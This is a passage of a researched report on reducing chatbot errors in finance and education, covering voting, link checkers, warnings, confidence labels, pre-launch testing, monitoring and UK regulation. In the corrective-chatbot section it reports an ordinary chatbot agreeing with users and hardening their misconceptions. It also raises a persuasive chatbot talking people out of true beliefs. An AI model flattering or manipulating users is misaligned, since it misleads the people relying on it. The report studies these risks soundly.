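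The provider could check that each cited passage supports the claim attached to it. A program splits the answer into claims and uses a second model to judge whether the cited passage supports each one. The tool then deletes or rewrites any claim that fails. This should catch an answer that cites Which? but doesn't follow its advice. None of the tests of consumer finance or coursework described so far compares the same tool with and without such a check, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The second model can also make mistakes, and each extra model call adds delay and expense.

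Neither measure does much about omissions, which made up more than half of the failures in Saturn's test. Every sentence in an answer can have a good source while the answer still leaves out a deadline. A checklist would probably help more. For example, before answering a question about pension withdrawals, the tool would have to confirm that its draft mentions tax. Saturn wrote lists like this to grade its 121 questions, so the method is feasible for common topics, though somebody would have to keep the lists up to date.

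### Passing calculations to another program

Language models can get easy sums wrong. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, Jill Barshay contrasts the probabilities that models use with the rules that calculations follow. A tool can avoid these errors by sending sums to a calculator. A rules engine is an ordinary program that does the sums and also applies stored facts, such as allowances and deadlines, to the user's case.

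Suppose a saver has paid £8,000 into an ISA this tax year and asks how much more she can add. The model passes the £8,000 to the rules engine, which subtracts it from the £20,000 limit and returns £12,000. The engine would also reject a plan to invest £25,000, the error that ChatGPT and Copilot missed. But if the model wrongly treats the £8,000 as last year's payment, the engine will return £20,000. If she then pays in that amount, she will exceed the limit by £8,000, even though the engine's arithmetic was correct.

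Once a model has a calculator, its remaining errors are mostly in how it reads the question. The best system on Vals AI's finance test could search and calculate, yet it failed about three tasks in ten. The test doesn't show how much the calculator helped. A rules engine costs more to maintain than a calculator, because experts have to write each rule and change it when the law changes. It makes most sense for questions that many customers ask and that have one correct answer.

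### Asking the same question ten times

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. In an early test, described in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to write worked solutions to about 75 textbook problems. They then collected ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer, and kept the answer with the most solutions, choosing at random if two tied.

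| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

(Six undergraduates marked the solutions and the figures average their counts, which is how 2% of 11 problems is possible.)

Today's models are far better at school algebra, so these error rates are out of date, but the contrast between algebra and statistics still shows when voting works. KQED reproduces an algebra problem that ChatGPT answered in three different ways, with seven of the ten answers right. The wrong answers were split, so none of them could win the vote. On about three of the 24 statistics problems, however, the most common answer was wrong.

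The effect of a vote depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. With ten attempts and random tie-breaks, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is:

| Chance that one attempt is right | If wrong answers are all different | If wrong answers are all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 40% | 96% | 27% |
| 20% | 65% | 2% |

Voting among a model's answers works very well even if the model is right only 40% of the time, as long as its wrong answers differ from each other, because two matching right answers are then enough to win. If the model always makes the same error, voting lowers its chance of being right from 40% to 27%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also describes large gains when errors are independent and no gain when they are perfectly correlated. It cites a 17.9-point improvement from voting on a set of school maths problems, so the wrong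 answers there must have varied widely.

Pardos and Bhandari do not establish why statistics did worse. The problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, which are easy to confuse. A model that confuses the two may do so on every attempt, whereas a mistake in rearranging an equation can give a different answer each time. Some statistics questions also have only a few plausible answers, so wrong answers are more likely to match.

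Newer models that reason before answering may repeat the same wrong answer more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

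Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which offset the damage. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their attempts right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. Across the eight models that Althoubi tested, a simple vote removed about a quarter of the errors on the main set of maths problems, whether or not the models reasoned. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a simple vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

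Abstention also fails on repeated errors if the tool treats disagreement between its answers as the sign of doubt. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which a standard measure of disagreement scored 0.88 at detecting wrong answers when those answers varied, where guessing would score 0.50. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all fifteen attempts, the measure scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, because a model that always repeats an error looks more certain than one that is sometimes right.

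Voting can make wrong answers more likely on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science problems, with votes of up to 64 answers. Althoubi reports that voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for another. Two signals of doubt that take little compute, including agreement among the first few answers, didn't show which problems to leave out of the vote.

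Shared errors also limit voting among different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. Tax questions are more like these legal questions than like algebra, since the answers depend on what a rule says. A provider would do better to use the best model, or give it the text of the rule, than to poll fifteen.

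### When a person can check once

Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. For a fixed set of exercises, it may be cheaper for a teacher to check a single answer to each. Bhandari checked every ChatGPT solution by hand, which took an average of 38 seconds each, or about 47 minutes in total. A tutoring program can then show the approved solutions to any number of students. Checking answers in advance doesn't work for a chatbot that students can ask anything, because nobody knows what they will ask.

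Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether the checked solutions helped people learn. They randomly assigned 274 adults to see ChatGPT's solutions, hints by human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT, 12 with the tutors' hints and 2 without hints. The difference between ChatGPT and the tutors was not statistically significant, and the ChatGPT group started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve. Because the researchers had removed the wrong solutions first, the trial doesn't show whether the vote alone would make ChatGPT's help safe. Barshay also points out that about 120 of the nearly 400 recruits never finished, although they were adults promised payment. Many schoolchildren would probably be less patient.

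### Automatic checks on references

A program can test a cited web address in seconds by trying to open it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, released a free tool that does this. If a page doesn't open, the tool looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A page with an archived copy once existed and has since gone offline. If there is no copy, the tool treats the address as probably invented, but this can be wrong because the archive has missed some real pages.

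The team first tested ten commercial systems, all now old. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links were probably invented and 5% to 18% did not work. The worst was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It also cited the most, with about 113 links per question, so a long list of sources does not guarantee reliable links. In a second test across 32 academic and professional fields, business had the lowest share of broken links (5.4%) and theology the highest (11.4%).

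Rao and colleagues then let three models use the checker on their own answers to 435 questions and replace any links that failed:

| Model | Broken links without the checker | Broken links with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the figures in the last column may be too low. The paper reports that 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were broken and 1.8% were probably invented. These figures are inconsistent, because by the paper's definition every invented link is also broken. Gemini's figures have the same problem. The checker also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to an existing page.

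The models seem to have cited fewer sources when they had to check them. In the larger test, GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question without the checker and 11 with it. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, called the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed the check, so assistants built on cheap models may not get the full benefit.

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. Rao and colleagues tested only whether pages exist, so their checker would accept a real page about the wrong country's tax rules. It also can't test references without links, although searching scholarly databases for their titles, as in the two large audits of fabricated references, can cover many of those. Removing broken links might even slightly increase misplaced trust, because a dead link gives readers who click it a reason to doubt the answer, and they lose that warning when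 the tool substitutes a live but irrelevant page.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Long explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so shorter chatbot answers are an obvious thing to try. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested them with learners in a science and technology subject in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. The shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic, probably because a faulty step is easier to see with less text around it. But learners didn't consult other resources any more often, and shorter answers can't help someone notice a false fact if they have nothing to compare it with.

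Another version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty about every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't use uncertainty expressed about every answer to identify which ones to doubt. If it works only by making them warier in general, they will also reject some good explanations. Li and colleagues also raise the problem of keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Like the team's earlier study, this one was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could explain part of the results.

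Shorter messages may help students in other ways too. *EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up for particular tasks. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's plan more often than they gave incorrect content. Extra controls then cut targeted failures per conversation by 65% in a study with 200 people, mostly by reducing overload and how often the chatbots asked several questions at once. However, the participants were only acting as students, and the controls may have made the chatbots less confusing without making them more accurate.

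### Warnings

A warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to display. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether such a warning changes what people do. Participants pretended to be doctors and judged whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones, which indicated whether the patient had an invented disease. An AI labelled each of the 60 images. It was wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of cells.

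The table shows how often people misjudged the images on which the AI was wrong:

| Experiment and message | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1: "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 29% | – |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can cut overreliance by about half. In the third, with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People without the AI did far better than those who used it, with or without the warning, so removing a bad tool protected people much more than warning them about it.

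Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy rate. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because the 13% and 20% groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly. They also report that warnings make people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake once the AI is gone. In the last part of the third experiment, when everybody worked alone, the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had not and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the protective effect of warnings is less certain than that comparison suggests.

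The warnings did not make people worse at judging the images on which the AI was right. This is encouraging, but the task was so easy that people could ignore the AI without doing worse. A saver who ignores a chatbot's correct explanation of pension tax may not know the answer herself. The warning was also, in effect, advice to trust one's own eyes, which does not help someone check a tax limit. Liao and Sundar's experiment, in which a warning icon alone did not reduce trust, is probably a better guide for factual questions.

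### Confidence labels

A confidence label should be more useful than a general warning because it can differ from one answer to the next. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time.

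On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high-confidence and wrong advice low-confidence, and people's scores rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and scores rose by only 2 points.

The researchers express people's mistakes as odds. If we treat these as ordinary odds, they convert roughly as follows:

| Label | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice |
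|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12% | 35% |
| Misleading | 32% | 86% |

Accurate labels helped people resist more of the wrong advice and accept more of the right advice. A general warning can't be expected to do both. Misleading labels had the opposite effect, and they did more harm by making people reject good advice than by making them accept bad advice.

Real labels would fall between these extremes. The accurate labels in this experiment always showed whether the advice was right. No model can detect its own errors that reliably, and the hidden confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured was far from perfect. Fregosi and colleagues also didn't test a group that saw the advice without a label, so the experiment can't show how accurate a label must be to be better than no label. Participants saw the puzzles in a fixed order, and some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

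A company that wants to add confidence labels could test them on questions with known answers. If 90% of the answers labelled "high" are right and 50% of those labelled "low" are, the labels are useful. If the figures are 80% and 75%, the company should probably leave the labels out, because users will assume a much larger difference in accuracy than there is. The company needs to test each subject separately, since a model's confidence may match its accuracy in algebra but not in inheritance tax.

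### A chatbot that disagrees with its user

Some errors begin with the user, and a tool that only answers the question won't correct them. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, built a chatbot to correct ten common misconceptions about money, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. It ran on GPT-4o, with explanations from finance professors included in its instructions. Participants rated their agreement with each misconception from −100 to 100, then discussed the one they believed most strongly with the chatbot.

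The second of three experiments compared this corrective chatbot with an ordinary one, which discussed the belief without instructions to correct it. Other participants wrote down their reasons for the belief or did an unrelated task. Compared with the unrelated task, the corrective chatbot reduced belief by 49 points. Neither the ordinary chatbot nor writing down reasons made a significant difference.

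The ordinary chatbot also hardened some people's beliefs. In the group that used it, 27.6% moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% in the group given the unrelated task. Eric So, one of the researchers, attributes the weak effect of off-the-shelf models partly to their tendency to agree with users, according to Zaino. The paper also gives a simpler reason, that GPT-4o did not consistently recognise the misconceptions as wrong. When the researchers asked it to rate the same statements five times, its average rating for several of them indicated agreement.

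The comparison was not entirely fair to the ordinary chatbot. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation over several turns, and only its users had to send enough relevant messages to stay in the analysis. The researchers kept 76% of the corrective chatbot's users and 99% of the ordinary chatbot's. These exclusions probably can't explain most of the effect, because the average reduction would still be about 37 points if the excluded users had changed no more than people who did the unrelated task. The extra turns are harder to rule out, because an ordinary chatbot might also have done better with more time.

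The change lasted at least ten days in the first experiment. On average, people moved towards neutrality rather than rejecting the misconception. In the third experiment, explanations pitched well below a person's financial knowledge reduced belief by 29 points less than explanations at the right level, while those pitched too high did about as well as matched ones. A provider might therefore do more harm by oversimplifying than by assuming some knowledge. However, people who knew little also found the chatbot more credible in the first experiment, regardless of its merits.

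The results for beliefs are strong, but they don't show what people did with their money. They also depend on the researchers knowing in advance which statements were false. A chatbot instructed to change people's minds might talk them out of true beliefs just as well, a possibility Ross and colleagues did not test. This risk is worth taking seriously because models in the conspiracy experiments could persuade people in either direction. A bank could reduce the risk by limiting corrections to a reviewed list, which might cover the £20,000 ISA limit and broader mistakes about investing.

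### Teaching people to check

Good trials of teaching students to check an AI's sources are hard to find. The closest study is Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, set in a second-year econometrics course at King's Business School in London. For marked coursework, 211 students had to find the errors in ChatGPT's answers. This is a good exercise because it made students use what the course had taught them, but the study did not test whether it improved their ability to catch errors later.

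Two months after the coursework, Dang and Nguyen sent students a survey. Half of the versions began by stating that few of their classmates had found the errors. Only 43 students replied. According to the paper's text, those who saw the statement were less confident that they could detect errors, but its table shows they were more confident. The paper is also inconsistent about whether 20% of students found the errors or failed to find them. It therefore provides no reliable evidence that the statement changed students' attitudes.

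*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a programming tutor that offers more direct practice. In one mode, the student gives instructions and the AI writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. This should suit beginners better than a lecture about hallucinations, since they learn what an error looks like in their own subject. But they know the mistakes are there, as Deutsch and Oca's students did, and may still miss errors in ordinary study.

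A proper trial would teach half of a class to open each cited page and compare it with the tool's claim. Some weeks later, the whole class would do an ordinary assignment using a tool whose answers contained a few planted errors, which the students would not be told about. The researchers would count how many of the errors and how many of the correct claims each student used. They would need to count the correct claims too because training that only made students suspicious would lower both numbers.

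Users can also learn to ask better questions. More academic questions led to better advice in Choukhmane's study, according to MIT Sloan. Few savers will ask questions that way, so it would be more practical for the tool to ask for missing details, as all five chatbots did when Which? asked how much someone could borrow.

### Which measures keep the right answers?

Only some of these experiments recorded both sides of the trade:

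| Measure | Wrong answers | Right answers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when two answers differ | About 30 fewer per 100 questions | 7 fewer per 100 | Short factual questions |
| Voting among ten answers | Fewer, unless the error repeats | More | Algebra and statistics |
| Constant uncertainty | Learners adopted fewer | Effect unclear | Science and technology learning |
| Warning about AI error | People followed fewer in two of three experiments | No loss, on an easy task | Simulated diagnosis |
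| Accurate confidence labels | People resisted more | People accepted more | Logic puzzles |
| Misleading confidence labels | People resisted fewer | People rejected more | Logic puzzles |
| Corrective chatbot | Weaker belief in misconceptions | Not tested | Personal finance |

Accurate confidence labels come closest to the ideal because they improved how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice. Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and immediate feedback had a similar effect, though a pension provider can't tell a customer today whether a 30-year decision was right. Voting also does well with both kinds of advice when the errors differ from one another, since it replaces wrong answers with right ones without any effort from the user.

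Education has more direct evidence than finance. Voting, shorter answers and constant uncertainty were all tested on coursework or with learners. Of these measures, only the corrective chatbot was tested on people's own beliefs about money. None of the experiments tested whether a remedy stopped savers from acting on a wrong tax limit or missing a deadline.

Combining measures helps most when they fail on different errors. Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, of which 60 vary between attempts and 40 are the same every time. A vote across repeated attempts might remove nearly all of the 60. Adding a rule to abstain when attempts disagree would then do little, because the other 40 answers don't vary. Adding a lookup of current official pages instead, if it corrected three quarters of the 40, would leave only about ten wrong answers.

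A pension provider would therefore do better to start with the approved page and a rules engine than with a warning or a vote. Most of its customers' questions depend on rules that somebody can write down, and many customers could not judge the answer themselves. A tutoring company can check its fixed exercises by hand and use voting for calculations that students make up. It might also ask students for their own answer first, as Fregosi's experiment did, so that they can compare it with the chatbot's.

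## Checks before and during use, and who is responsible

A saver can decide whether to check an answer, but a bank that puts a chatbot in its app determines how often all its customers receive wrong ones. The same is true of a college that gives every student a tutoring bot. Both have to run their own tests, because published benchmarks use different questions and documents and so can't be used to predict the error rate their users will see.

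### What to ask before launch

The best test questions are ones people have already asked. A bank can take a random sample from its call transcripts and website searches, and a school can collect questions from lessons and emails. Questions staff make up tend to be too tidy. Real users forget to say which country they live in, get product names wrong and ask two things at once.

A random sample will contain few of the cases most likely to go wrong, so the testers should add more of them:

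| Type of question | Bank | School | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | How should I invest my £25,000 ISA allowance? | Why does Macbeth kill Banquo with his own hands? | Corrects the mistake |
| Recently changed rule | How much of my savings is safe if the bank fails? | Which poems are in this year's exam? | Gives the current rule and its date |
| Outside the tool's job | Which fund should I put my whole pension in? | Can you write my assessed essay? | Declines and says who can help |

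The test should pair each question the tool should decline with a similar one it should answer, such as what a pension fund is or how to plan an essay. Otherwise a tool could get full marks on this part of the test by refusing everything. When a rule is about to change, the testers can ask the same question the day before and the day after. ChatGPT was still giving the old limit on protected savings three months after the limit rose.

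The testers should report the added questions separately, because mixing them in distorts the overall rate. Suppose a tool gets 2 of 200 ordinary questions wrong and 30 of 100 questions with a false premise. The combined error rate is 10.7%. If only 2% of customers' questions contain a false premise, the rate they will meet is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%

At 50,000 questions a month, that is 490 wrong answers to ordinary questions and 300 to questions with a false premise. Questions with a false premise make up only 2% of the total but account for more than a third of the errors, so those errors are worth fixing early.

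### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a tool correctly answers 300 independent questions drawn at random from those that customers ask. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of doing this, and a worse tool would have a smaller chance. The perfect score therefore gives 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below about 1%. For any perfect score, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of questions.

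| Questions, all answered correctly | Error rate is probably below | Wrong answers this allows per 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower. But a bank that has tested 300 questions without finding an error still can't rule out 500 wrong answers a month. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 wrong answers a month.

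The limit is also much higher for any one topic. If 20 of the 300 questions were about pension withdrawals, a perfect score on those 20 shows only that the error rate for such questions is probably below 14%. A bank that worries most about pension withdrawals needs several hundred questions on that topic.

A test result is even weaker evidence when a bank tests several tools and picks the best. If it tests five tools that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 22%. Rerunning the same questions after the developer has fixed the errors also weakens the result, because a perfect score then shows only that the developer fixed those answers. The bank needs new questions to learn how often the tool is wrong elsewhere.

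### Why five runs are not five questions

Saturn asked each of its questions five times. A bank might do the same with 60 questions and report 300 correct answers, but these would not support the 1% limit. Some errors recur every time, like the two mechanics mistakes that GPT-5.1 repeated in all hundred attempts. If every error recurs like this, the four repeat runs add no information, and the bank has tested only 60 questions. A perfect score on 60 questions gives a limit of about 4.9%, or 2,400 wrong answers a month.

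Even if the tool's errors vary from run to run, the extra runs only test how it handles those 60 questions. If none of them is about inheritance tax, the runs can't uncover errors on that subject. Asking about the ISA limit in thirty different wordings has the same weakness, because the answers all depend on one fact.

Asking the same question several times helps find errors that appear only some of the time. If the tool gets a question wrong 20% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of showing the error, and five runs have a 67% chance of showing it at least once. A sensible plan is to spend most of the marking budget on different questions, then repeat those where a mistake would do serious harm.

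### Who marks the answers

Experts are the best markers, but a bank that wants to mark 3,000 answers will probably use a language model for most of them. The model's own mistakes can then badly distort the measured error rate. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model catches 90% of the wrong answers but also fails 3% of the right ones, it will flag 18 wrong answers and about 29 right ones. The measured error rate will be 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

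An expert can remove the false alarms by reading the 47 flagged answers. The two missed errors are much harder to find, because they are among the 953 answers the model passed. An easier way to measure how often the model misses errors would be for the experts to write 100 wrong answers of the kind they fear most, including several that leave out a deadline, and count how many the model catches.

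Carnegie Mellon University's *EduWild*, the study of teacher-configured chatbots mentioned in the previous section, shows how researchers do this and where it can fall short. Two of them read 45 conversations and looked for 29 kinds of failure. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between sets of labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers' labels had a kappa of 0.71. After they settled their differences, the model GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.85 against the agreed labels.

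This is a good result for the 29 kinds of failure taken together, but it is weak evidence of how well the model identifies wrong content. The model later found wrong content in about 10% of conversations, so a sample of 45 would contain only four or five examples. The researchers had also revised their definitions after disagreeing about the same 45 conversations, which may have made those conversations easier for the model to label than new ones.

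### EduWild: chatbots that teachers built

The conversations in *EduWild* come from an online course on AI for university and college teachers. The teachers built chatbots on Playlab, a non-profit website, by writing instructions in ordinary English and attaching files such as a syllabus. *EduWild* has 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots. In many of them, teachers were testing their own chatbots, so the failure rates are based on 900 conversations in which the intended users, mostly students, talked to 35 chatbots.

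The chatbot's most common failure was skipping a step that the teacher's instructions required, which happened in 53.8% of conversations. In 37.1%, it gave too much information or asked several questions at once. It broke an explicit limit set by the teacher in 16.6% and gave wrong content in 10.1%. A school that checked only whether the answers were true would have missed most of these failures.

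The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Chatbots gave away the answer too early in 8.6% of the 900 conversations, or about 77. About 61 of those came from one chatbot, which did so in roughly 54% of its 113 conversations, so fixing it would have prevented more early answers than fixing the other 34 combined.

Teachers tested their chatbots, and for the chatbots they released, 60% of the teachers' own conversations took place before any student used the chatbot. But a teacher's conversation typically lasted 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for a student's. Both had about the same number of messages, but teachers typed less and replied faster. Teachers also know what the chatbot is supposed to do next and may unconsciously write messages that help it do so.

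The researchers then built a set of controls that ran around each chatbot without changing the teacher's instructions. The controls reminded the model about six common failures, made it introduce itself, and kept a list of the steps the teacher wanted. The team randomly assigned 200 American college students to ten of the chatbots, with or without the controls. The table shows the share of conversations with each failure:

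| Failure | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke the teacher's limits | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave wrong content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Did not explain its role | 6.9% | 0.9% |

The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, or by 65.2%, but wrong content accounted for only 9% of that fall. The drop in wrong content is still encouraging because it is proportionally large and unlikely to be due to chance. Plausible values for that drop range from 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points.

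With the controls, 55.7% of conversations still contained at least one of the 29 kinds of failure, and in nearly a third the chatbot skipped a required step. The share in which the chatbot gave the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 people in each group, this rise could easily be chance, but it would matter if it were real, because students who get answers without working for them may learn less, which the study did not measure. The study used one model to score both groups on the same failures that the controls told the chatbots to avoid, so independent human marking might find a smaller improvement.

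### Checks during use

Tests before launch can't include next year's tax rules or models that don't exist yet. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the Mills Review calls for moving away from validating models only at deployment.

Later checks depend on good records. In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA, 2025), which oversees American brokerage firms, suggests that firms store the tool's prompts and outputs, track which version of the model was in use and when, and have people check regularly for errors. For an assistant with retrieval, it would also make sense to save the passages it found, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the wrong page or from a misreading of the right one. Stored conversations can contain salaries, debts or a pupil's difficulties, so the organisation has to decide who may read them and when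 to delete them.

Nobody can read 50,000 answers a month, and a purely random sample mostly finds trivial errors. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about pension withdrawals, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 49,000 are routine, with a rate of 1%. Staff have time to read 500 answers:

| How staff choose the 500 | Pension errors found | Routine errors found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 4.9 |
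| 300 pension, 200 routine | 6 | 2 |

With the random sample, staff would find about one pension error every five months. With the second plan, they would find six in one month, and the 200 routine answers they read would still be enough to notice if the error rate for everyday questions rises sharply. Staff have to sort answers by the topic of the question because they don't know which ones are wrong until they read them.

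Users also need a way to reach a person. A "talk to someone" button helps customers who suspect an error, but many of the people at greatest risk don't suspect one. The tool should therefore pass certain questions to a person automatically, such as those about pension transfers or falling behind on rent. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that some financial firms already use AI to route complaints to a person based on how serious they are.

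Correcting an error in the tool does not help the people it has already misled. A bank whose customers log in can search its records for everyone who received the wrong limit and send them the right one, ideally before the end of the tax year. It could not do this for a published document, because nobody can trace the readers. Anonymous users can't be traced either. The students in *EduWild* opened the chatbots through links without accounts, so a teacher who found a serious mistake could only announce it to the whole class.

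### When the model changes

A new version of the model needs a new test, even if the developer describes it as an improvement. Comparing the error totals of the old and new versions is a weak test. A version that is wrong 1% of the time will make about three errors in 300 questions, but one that is wrong twice as often will still make three or fewer about 15% of the time, so a bank could easily miss the change.

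It is better to ask both versions the same questions and compare each pair of answers. If 270 of the 300 pairs agree in substance, an expert needs to read only the other 30 and decide which version was right. The bank can also keep a list of every error it has fixed and check that none has come back. It shouldn't count those questions towards the error rate, because it has already corrected the tool on them.

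A bank that rents its model from another company may not know when the model changes. More than 20 leading models came out between late 2025, when Mills began work, and July 2026. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of a new version and keep the old one running until the bank has finished testing. Someone at the bank also needs the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee.

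### American brokers

FINRA's report offers suggestions on testing and record-keeping for firms to consider, but creates no new legal requirements. It also doesn't relieve firms of their existing duties, which include supervising outsourced work. A broker that gives a client a false figure can't expect to escape its obligations because a supplier's model produced it.

The next edition of FINRA's oversight report, for 2027, came out on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The new edition emphasizes AI agents, which can compound hallucinated errors. If an agent takes ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and nothing corrects an earlier mistake, it gets the whole task right only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

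FINRA suggests stricter safeguards for agents than for chatbots. These include narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut the agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. The last safeguard should limit the damage from a false answer most, because a person still has to act on the answer before any money moves.

### Why British schemes don't cover ChatGPT

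British law regulates financial activities, not technologies. A company needs authorisation from the FCA if it carries out a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, by way of business. Giving personal recommendations about investments is one such activity, but giving general information about them is not. The Treasury defines the boundary of what needs authorisation, known as the "regulatory perimeter", and the FCA can recommend changes.

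A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers is still regulated and has the same duties as it would without one. Under the Consumer Duty, it must act to deliver good outcomes for customers, and under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are accountable for how the bank is run. A customer who receives bad advice can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

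OpenAI and Google are not acting as regulated firms when someone asks ChatGPT or Gemini about a pension, so the Ombudsman, which handles complaints about regulated firms' activities, cannot rule against them. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays when an authorised firm has failed and can't meet claims itself. Even if ChatGPT were regulated, the scheme would not normally pay for a wrong answer while OpenAI was solvent. The complaint would go to OpenAI and then the Ombudsman.

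A saver who follows a chatbot's advice may buy the investment from a regulated broker. She keeps her usual rights against the broker if it loses her money or misdescribes the fund, but the broker isn't responsible for what the chatbot told her. Consumer law may help in some cases. Mills cites a 2025 report by the Law Commission, which found that how well consumer law works for AI depends on the context, and that the law may need reform. A court claim over a lost tax allowance would cost many savers more than they could recover.

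Some lawyers think the existing rules already reach further than the FCA accepts. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, but accepts that there are legal complications. The argument has some force, because if a user types in her age, salary and savings and the chatbot names a fund for her, the reply looks a lot like a personal recommendation. It is less clear that a company whose tool covers every subject from recipes to software is giving investment advice "by way of business". Mills says the FCA should examine how that test applies to general-purpose tools.

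### What the FCA has done since July

In his report, published on 6 July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose tools within three to six months. The review would look at how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and at the risk of harm. The FCA would then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills also suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA seek new powers, including one to set rules for a particular activity without requiring full authorisation.

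The decision rests with the FCA, and accounts of its plans differ. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* states that the FCA will carry out the review. In early September, members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over whether to regulate ChatGPT and similar tools (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reports that just over a week later the FCA was still considering whether to hold a review.

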